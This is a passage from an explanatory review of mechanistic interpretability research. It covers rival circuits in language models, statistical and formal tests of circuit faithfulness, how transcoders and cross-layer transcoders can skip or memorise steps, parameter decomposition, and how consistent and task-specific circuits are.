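In other experiments on XOR networks, researchers tried to choose between two circuits that were both right on all four inputs. When they added noise to the inputs, both circuits sometimes disagreed with the network. One seemed to follow the network's logits less closely but matched its final answers more often, so the ranking depended on the measure. Inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10, did not distinguish them either. When the researchers trained the network without noise, the candidate circuits differed more, but one handled noise better and another did better on unusual inputs.

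The researchers then changed the activity of individual neurons. For a neuron inside the circuit, they made the same change in the network and in the circuit and compared the effects. Changing a neuron outside the circuit should have made little difference to the network's output.

| Neuron changed | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Within the normal range | One candidate followed the network slightly more closely |
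| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Most candidates passed |
| Outside the circuit | Within the normal range | Both leading candidates passed |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Every candidate failed |

Only normal values inside the circuit favoured one of the two candidates, and the researchers did not consider the gap large enough to decide between them. Extreme values inside the circuit probably pushed the neurons to their maximum output, where the candidates behave alike. The last row shows that neurons left out of an explanation can still affect the decision, although only under conditions that might never occur in use.

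### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the two-name task (IOI) in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the other on every test prompt. Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

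Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real ones shared about twice as many. The real circuits still differ greatly, but the small part they share may matter more than its size suggests.

Chen and colleagues looked for such a part and found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit nothing directs the head's attention, so it probably attends equally to every word and lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary" because John appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right name by counting, using a head that normally lowers the right answer's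 logit.

Chen and colleagues argue that the rival circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike backup heads that take over only after damage. The circuits' edges do carry information in normal use. But the tests show that each circuit is sufficient when everything else is set to zero, which never happens in normal use, so they can't show how much the intact model relies on any of the circuits. Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rival circuits must exist, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some with few edges in common will produce almost the same output.

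Circuits with different edges can work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in Pythia models that differed in structure but could replace one another, and suggest that a search picks one from a set of interchangeable circuits. If so, a description of what the circuit does might be reliable even if the list of edges isn't.

The same question applies to small groups of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activity from a simpler question whose answer was the middle step, such as Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the middle step on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

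Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so a group can cause an answer without any one of its neurons being essential. Yavuz found such pairs more often when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), but chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

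In another test, 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B looked important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activity with values from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on the neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

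### Statistical tests of published circuits

A high score is easier to judge against a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence:** after a researcher removes the circuit, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
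- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing their edges.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two from Tracr models, whose computation is known in advance, behaved as expected. Two others came from very small models. The one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The last two, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

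The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. Tests of necessity were less informative because removing either circuit, by patching in values from corrupted prompts, did more damage than removing the entire model. A large effect from removal therefore does not by itself show that a circuit is good.

These tests don't rule out rival circuits, because a circuit can easily beat random ones even when an equally good circuit with different edges exists. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the researchers found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real departure.

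### Formal guarantees

Tests on sampled prompts can miss failures on others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a continuous range. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use verification software to check this limit. A related guarantee holds when the parts outside the circuit are set to any values they could take over a range of inputs, not only to zeros or averages.

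Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using an invented network with inputs A and B. Its six components compute B, A, A, A XOR B, A XOR B, and 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Since XOR of any value with itself is 0, the matching pairs cancel and the final output is always B.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | B, A, A, A XOR B, A XOR B |
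| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | B, A, A |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | A, A XOR B |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | B |

The "B, A, A" circuit shows how testing one component at a time can mislead. Each of the three seems essential, but the two copies of A only cancel each other. The last two circuits in the table share no components, yet both match the network on every input and neither contains anything unnecessary. A proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore doesn't rule out a completely different circuit with the same guarantees. Choosing the smallest circuit would select the one with only B, but the network runs all six components.

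Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image models, not language models. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could become unfaithful after tiny changes to the input.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. The method repeats the search with random deletions and leaves components unclassified when their place in the circuit is uncertain. This addresses the instability seen in the 77 pruning runs, but a search can return the same wrong circuit every time. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen dataset and the specified kind of change.

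### Blaming the pruning

The replication's conclusion was that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training has failed. Chen and colleagues provide some support for this from GPT-2, where they repeated an existing mask-training method on IOI from different random starting points. The two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when training rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when it rewarded matching the full model's output over its whole vocabulary. A better objective therefore made the search more consistent, though most edges could still differ.

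Other evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Gao and colleagues also trained mappings between the internal states of a sparse model and an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. The results are preliminary, but the experiment tests an intermediate step in an ordinary model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace dense models.

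Random or adversarial ablation is a harder test than removing everything outside the circuit at once. Random ablation removes random subsets of those parts, while adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging subset. Researchers who work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, adopted these tests after encountering the problem of cancelling parts. In the example with contributions of +3.0 and −3.0, the optimiser would remove only the +3.0 component and turn "yes" into "no". An optimiser that can choose a different subset for each prompt can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the researchers make it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

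This test might miss the circuits that choose "him" or "her" by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. On the prompts used for pruning, the rest of the model favours the same answer as the circuit, so restoring parts of it may not reveal the difference. The difference is obvious on prompts where both names have the same gender.

### When any accurate circuit will do

For some purposes, it may not matter which circuit is the real one. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what a model will do or helps people control it, even if other explanations do so equally well. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers state in advance what an explanation is for.

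The comparison with physics works only for circuits that keep agreeing with the model. The two physics formulations agree in every case, but many of the pruned pronoun circuits agreed with the model only when the two names differed in gender. Anyone who wants a circuit only for prediction still has to test it on the kinds of prompts they plan to use it on.

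## Does an attribution graph show the steps the original model takes?

An attribution graph shows the steps of a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the original model's MLP blocks. These steps can differ from the original model's even when every output matches. In toy networks whose steps researchers know, transcoders have memorised training examples and skipped intermediate steps. The evidence from language models is less direct. When researchers intervene on the original model, the effects one layer later mostly agree with those in the replacement model, but the agreement weakens over further layers.

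### Memorising instead of computing

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a very small example. The model receives a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so for −3 the two neurons give 0 and 3. A transcoder that Olah trained on random lists learned the same solution as the model.

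Olah then repeated one list, whose first three numbers were 1 and the rest 0, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list and output all three 1s at once. The original model has no such mechanism. The transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty limits how many features are active, and recalling the list takes one active feature, while computing the three absolute values separately takes three. The transcoder memorised the list only when there was both repetition and a penalty, and memorisation increased with the product of the two.

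Suppose the memorising feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active.

| First three inputs | Original model | Three separate features | One memorising feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

All three columns match for the repeated list. When the first input falls to 0.9, the model lowers only the first output, but the memorising feature lowers all three. A graph built from this feature would wrongly show the second output depending on the first and third inputs.

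The Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. This removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly wrong. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty without computing as the model does, by using barely active features with steep slopes. Olah calls the results very preliminary.

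Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of single-layer transcoders with those of the MLP blocks they replace in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. The match was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same pattern of slopes. The transcoder features that copy single neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Most of what the transcoder learned beyond copying neurons therefore captured little of how the MLP block responds to small changes.

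The best achievable score is probably below 1. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons, its Jacobian also reflects everything else those neurons represent, and Olah argues that a good transcoder should ignore that part of the Jacobian. Nobody knows how far below 1 the best score is, so a score of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and trained a simple correction to the block's output. These simplified blocks reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the original blocks' activity less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves their reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

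### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to all later layers, have a further way to go wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates it in a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two layers:

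First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1, meaning true. If only one of the two XORs is true, the sum e + f + g + h is 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate results.

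A graph from this CLT would run straight from the inputs to the answer, although the real network's answer depends on the intermediate results. If a researcher sets e to 0 in the example above, i falls to 0 and the network's answer changes to false. The CLT's answer stays true because the feature that writes it reads only the inputs. A single-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step.

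The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Anthropic's version, each active feature adds tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a) to the penalty, where a is the feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of its joined decoder vectors, and c is a setting. Suppose c is 1 and a model computes something in four steps, one per layer.

| Solution | Joined decoder length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Four features, each with activation 1 and one decoder vector of length 1 | 1 each | 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 |
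| One early feature with activation 1 and four decoder vectors of length 1 | √4 = 2 | tanh(2) = 0.96 |

The shortcut's penalty is less than a third as large, because concatenating vectors increases their length slowly and tanh levels off. A lookup table needs a separate feature for each combination of inputs, but the penalty counts only active features, and a large dictionary has more than enough.

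This argument is strongest for small problems. A CLT can easily learn a table covering 16 inputs, but ordinary text has far too many combinations to list, so a CLT for a language model may have to learn more of the steps the model actually takes.

### Shorter paths in language models

CLTs do give shorter graphs for language models. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from the words of the prompt to the output has a length of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. They again use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as their example.

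A shorter path is easier to read because it has fewer links to interpret. It is also less likely to be incomplete, because the trace stops at any step for which the transcoder has no feature, and everything earlier is lost. But the shorter path has a different causal structure from the original model. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

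The 2026 paper looked for signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders, trained together on the same data, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's positive contributions to the top output came from features in the first two layers, while those of the single-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly across layers.

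Neither result proves that the CLTs skipped anything. A CLT is meant to replace repeated copies of a feature with one early feature, and this would also shift activity towards the first layers. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should persist if later layers only strengthen the same signal, and fail if they transform it into something new.

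The two kinds of transcoder give explanations that differ most clearly for how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT licence, a standard text attached to much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%.

- **Single-layer transcoders:** One group of features promotes words related to selling, and another promotes present-tense verbs because the text is a list of such verbs. The model seems to apply general grammar and add a small memorised correction.
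- **Cross-layer transcoder:** Features that promote "sell" connect mostly to first- and second-layer features, which respond to particular tokens or are active on almost everything. The model seems to have memorised the text.

The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the present-tense features. Yet these features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, which the model could not have memorised.

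The original model responded as the single-layer account predicts, which supports that account. But the result does not show how much the model relies on grammar and how much on memory when it completes the real licence. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right in this case and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the single-layer transcoders.

### Does a missing step matter?

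When the researchers presented this work online, some readers doubted that the missing steps were a problem. One pointed out that a single layer could solve the XOR task correctly, so it might not matter which circuit the CLT shows. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps. The same reader suggested that the licence example might reflect just one missing feature. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic, but agreed that they needed more cases.

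Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the toy CLT and the network give different answers. Such inputs are easy to find for a lookup table. Suppose one of its features is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). Among the 16 training inputs, it responds only when a and c are true and b and d are false. Now let a = 1.5, b = −1.5, and c = d = 0. In the network, e = 2 and i = 1, so the answer is true. The lookup feature gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 0, so its answer is false.

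The researchers thought that faithfulness required more than correct prediction, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input but take different steps. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or recalled it, but not to someone who only wants to predict answers.

In practice, researchers would do much the same work under either position. They can't test every new input, so a guess about the model's steps helps them choose which ones to test. For example, the lookup feature above fails on some inputs outside the range it was trained on, so inputs outside that range are the ones to test.

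Possible remedies are largely untested. The researchers prefer to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as using four features. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but it could still hide steps within that range.

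### Intervening on the original model

Since a graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues checked it against the original model in two ways. In one, they ablated each feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the resulting changes in later features' activity with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. The graph therefore predicts fairly well which features affect which others. The correlation is weaker evidence about the exact size of an effect, and no evidence about whether the effect is an increase or a decrease, because the comparison ignored signs.

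The other check made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The squared error was about 40% of the size of the real change. Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could become drastically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the replacement model does not.

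Single-layer transcoders did about equally well at predicting direction. They made smaller errors than CLTs one layer after the change, but errors grew slightly faster in the largest single-layer transcoders. Skipping layers may help here, because a shorter path gives errors fewer chances to build up. So this test doesn't show that CLTs are less faithful overall, but it doesn't look for missing steps either. Both models had the same frozen attention patterns, so the test didn't measure how a change affects attention.

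The method also guarantees some apparent confirmations. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of "yes". A researcher suppresses A in the original model, and B becomes weaker. This is hardly evidence for the graph, because the researcher has removed exactly what A adds to the residual stream, and B takes input from that part of the stream through fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues say that the effect on B comes "for free", at least when attention is frozen. The researcher learns more by checking whether C and the logit then change as the graph predicts.

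Ameisen and colleagues also describe the interventions in their case studies as coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features, often by large amounts, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Success under these conditions supports the main outline of a graph, but not each of its edges.

Testing features individually is harder still. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single CLT feature had no effect for most features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama made any difference, which the paper attributes to redundancy among the features. Removing one feature may therefore change nothing even if its group is important. This is a reason to test groups despite the loss of detail.

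### Checking a known mechanism

Researchers can also test a CLT on a task that has already been studied by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in June 2025, uses the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

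Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and used it to trace the output on this prompt. Goodfire then varied the starting year and measured which endings each important feature promoted.

| Feature | When it contributes | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Almost any starting year | Mainly endings above 60 |
| Middle range | Starting years 6 to 14 | Endings from 10 to about 30 |
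| Near 11 | Starting year 11 only | Endings around 11 |
| Small numbers | Starting years below 27 | Low endings, including wrong ones |
| Even and odd | Odd starting years | Even endings |

The CLT found features that are clearly relevant to comparing numbers, without the careful manual experiments that the earlier work needed. But the mechanism looks different. The neurons adjust their effect to the starting year, while the most influential CLT feature for the ending 18 hardly does, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Other features cover such narrow ranges that Goodfire compares them to special-case lookups. The feature for even and odd numbers has no clear counterpart among the neurons, and seems to respond more generally to opposites, as in "pros and cons".

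Some of this difference could come from how Goodfire chose the features. It selected them on a single prompt, so a feature that responds only to 11 is not surprising, and other starting years may have similar features. It also measured only each feature's direct effect on the output, leaving out effects through other features. The earlier account is also an imperfect standard, because the published Greater-Than circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests. The result suggests that the CLT divides the computation differently from the neurons, but it does not show that the CLT has the wrong algorithm.

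Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison for addition in Llama-3.1-8B and found the known mechanism in three open transcoders. Earlier work had traced part of the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer, and some transcoder features closely copied these neurons. Ablating these features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect, and the researchers consider them a by-product of training.

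Shabalin and Piotrowski also have early evidence against the links between layers. In two open CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less similar it tended to be to any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that these long-range connections do not reflect the original computation. That is consistent with the skipped steps in the toy network, but a feature could differ from every neuron and still describe something that many neurons do together.

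### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition, which splits the model's own weights into simpler pieces, avoids building a substitute network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UVᵀ is a subcomponent that detects activity in one direction, V, and writes in another, U. The subcomponents and the remainder Δ add up exactly to the original matrix. Transcoders have much wider layers than the model they imitate, so they can learn computations the model could not perform. Subcomponents are part of the original weights and can't introduce a new kind of layer.

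Many different sums would give the same matrix, so training must select a useful one. At each token, a second network assigns each subcomponent a score from 0 to 1 for how necessary it is. The subcomponent's strength can then be set anywhere from that score to 1, which is full strength. Training makes the scores as low as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same, both when the strengths are random and when an optimiser sets them to change the output as much as possible.

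The last requirement is meant to prevent memorising. If a decomposition had a separate piece for every training example, each piece would reproduce the output on its own example with the others switched off. But the others may have any strength from 0 to 1, and turning them on would spoil the output. The method was also less prone than transcoders to create narrow features. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used almost all the features they were given.

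In the main decomposition, an average of 205 of the about 10,000 subcomponents in use were necessary at each token. Many had a recognisable role, including some in the attention layers, which transcoders leave intact. One pair, for example, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once.

The match with the original model is far from perfect. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the average prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. When the optimiser took 20 steps to find the most damaging strengths for the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83, but with 160 steps it was 25. Some combinations of these subcomponents therefore still matter a great deal.

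Bushnaq and colleagues then traced a pronoun prediction. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once without the optimiser's attacks and once with them.

| Search | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" using only these | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
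| With attacks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two clear paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the other promotes a pronoun in response to the verb "lost". Together they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But they leave out the parts that suppress other answers, so their prediction collapses when the optimiser restores some of the missing subcomponents. The graph with 150 subcomponents is more complete, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it.

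Both paths seem to exist in the original model. They are also the two strongest paths in the larger graph, and removing one subcomponent from the gender path changed the model's top prediction to "his". On the matching prompt about a prince, 95 of the 150 subcomponents appeared again, including those for the verb. The small graph therefore summarizes the main influences reasonably well but omits much of what the prediction depends on.

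Bushnaq and colleagues say that even the larger graph is not a full explanation. They distinguish an attribution graph, which records how strongly each part influenced another on one prompt, from a computational graph, which specifies how each part's value follows from the others. Nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone. Each edge in their graph is a part's activity multiplied by a slope, and very different calculations can give the same product.

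| Calculation | Output | Edge from x | Edge from y | Output if x becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × y | 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 |
| 2x + 3y | 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |

Both graphs have two edges of size 6, but their outputs differ, and removing x has a different effect in each. The edges in a transcoder graph carry more information, because they add up to each feature's input on the traced prompt. But the graph uses attention patterns and error terms from a run of the original model, so a new prompt requires running that model again.

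## Does a circuit hold for other prompts, and only for its own task?

A circuit can match a model's decisions well on average and still explain little about a particular one. It also needs to be consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across prompts, and specific, meaning that the model doesn't use those parts for every task. Suppose researchers find a circuit for questions such as "Is Lyon in France?". If the model answers "Is Turin in Italy?" with other parts, the circuit does not cover that question. If the model also uses the circuit's parts to add numbers, they may be necessary for the answer without explaining why it is "yes". Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, while circuits of single neurons were specific but not consistent.

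### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the two-name task (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in a passage, and the easier and harder sets of ARC science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's nodes with EAP-IG or relevance patching and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of every node that appeared in at least half of these one-prompt circuits. Their measure of consistency is

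Reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where S is the task's circuit, Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, and n is the number of prompts. For example, suppose three prompts have circuits with the parts ABCD, ABCE and ABFG. A, B and C each appear in at least half of the circuits, and they make up 75%, 75% and 50% of the three circuits, so reuse is 67%.

Removing any large part of a model tends to lower its accuracy, so Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components from outside it, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They defined necessity as the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 90% intact, 72% without the random set and 18% without the circuit, necessity is (72 − 18) / 90 = 60%.

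To measure specificity, they recorded how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that removing another task's circuit reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as removing the task's own. The table gives the median for reuse and averages for the other two measures.

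| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

### Why the larger parts recur

Reuse of heads and MLP blocks is high partly because there are few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes (heads and MLP blocks), of which only 26 are MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranked nearly all of those 26 near the top on every task. A circuit with 10% of the nodes therefore consisted of roughly the same MLP blocks whatever the task. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and for IOI were identical. Too few MLP blocks remained outside these circuits for the random control to match them exactly, so the necessity figures for Gemma are less reliable.

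Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the parts they shared and the parts unique to each. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts unique to one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. But removing the parts unique to addition's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks, so some task-specific circuits do exist at this scale.

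The logical-expression task is the closest of the six to a yes-or-no decision. Its circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing random parts, which suggests that a part can recur without being important. But the result is hard to interpret because four of the five models were right only 57% to 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

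### Why neurons seldom recur

Although neuron reuse is low overall, circuits for prompts of the same task share a small, important core. In Gemma 2 2B, each one-prompt circuit had about 24,000 neurons, and on average 2,242 neurons appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. These are less than 1% of the model's neurons, but their average necessity was 57%. Thousands of other neurons in the circuits vary from prompt to prompt. Some of these probably matter little and only fill the 10% quota, but even in circuits with 1% of the neurons, neurons were reused far less than heads and blocks.

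Features might do better than neurons, because each one is meant to match a single concept. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B with features from published sparse autoencoders. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the improvement came from addition. The features were about as specific as neurons. This is a preliminary result from one model, and the features did not come from transcoders, so it doesn't settle whether the features in attribution graphs recur.

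On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing the top features for each individual prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The per-prompt test also removed many more features, which may account for part of the difference.

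### Shared parts as general-purpose machinery

Li and Subramani also consider that circuits may overlap between tasks because models learn general operations and use them for many purposes. A low specificity gap would then reflect how the model works, not a failure of the method.

The best evidence for this comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which compared IOI with questions about the colours of objects in GPT-2 Medium. The two circuits shared 78% of their heads, and these heads did largely the same jobs. The heads that normally steer the model away from the wrong name were also active on the colour questions but received misleading signals. Making the model behave more like the IOI circuit sharply raised its accuracy on the colour questions. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because researchers used what they knew about one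 task to improve the model on another.

Overlap between unrelated tasks is harder to explain this way. Addition and science questions also shared most of their important parts in some models, though no obvious algorithm would solve both. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 parts in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that seems to have little to do with a prompt's content. Another attended to whatever the task was about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% on the names in IOI.

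An attention head that finds the relevant words helps the model answer, but it does the same job whether the answer is "true" or "false". A circuit that lists only parts like this therefore can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other. To explain the choice, it also has to include the information that passes through those parts.

### Different methods, different circuits

Different methods can find different circuits for the same task in the same model. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the overlap between EAP-IG and relevance patching on the same task averaged 0.23, while the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected these circuits more than the choice of task did.

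EAP-IG tends to select more MLP blocks and more parts from early layers. The two methods' scores for the same parts on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36, so the methods differ substantially in how they rank the parts, not only in where they set the cutoff for importance. Without a known mechanism to compare the circuits with, we can't tell which is more accurate.

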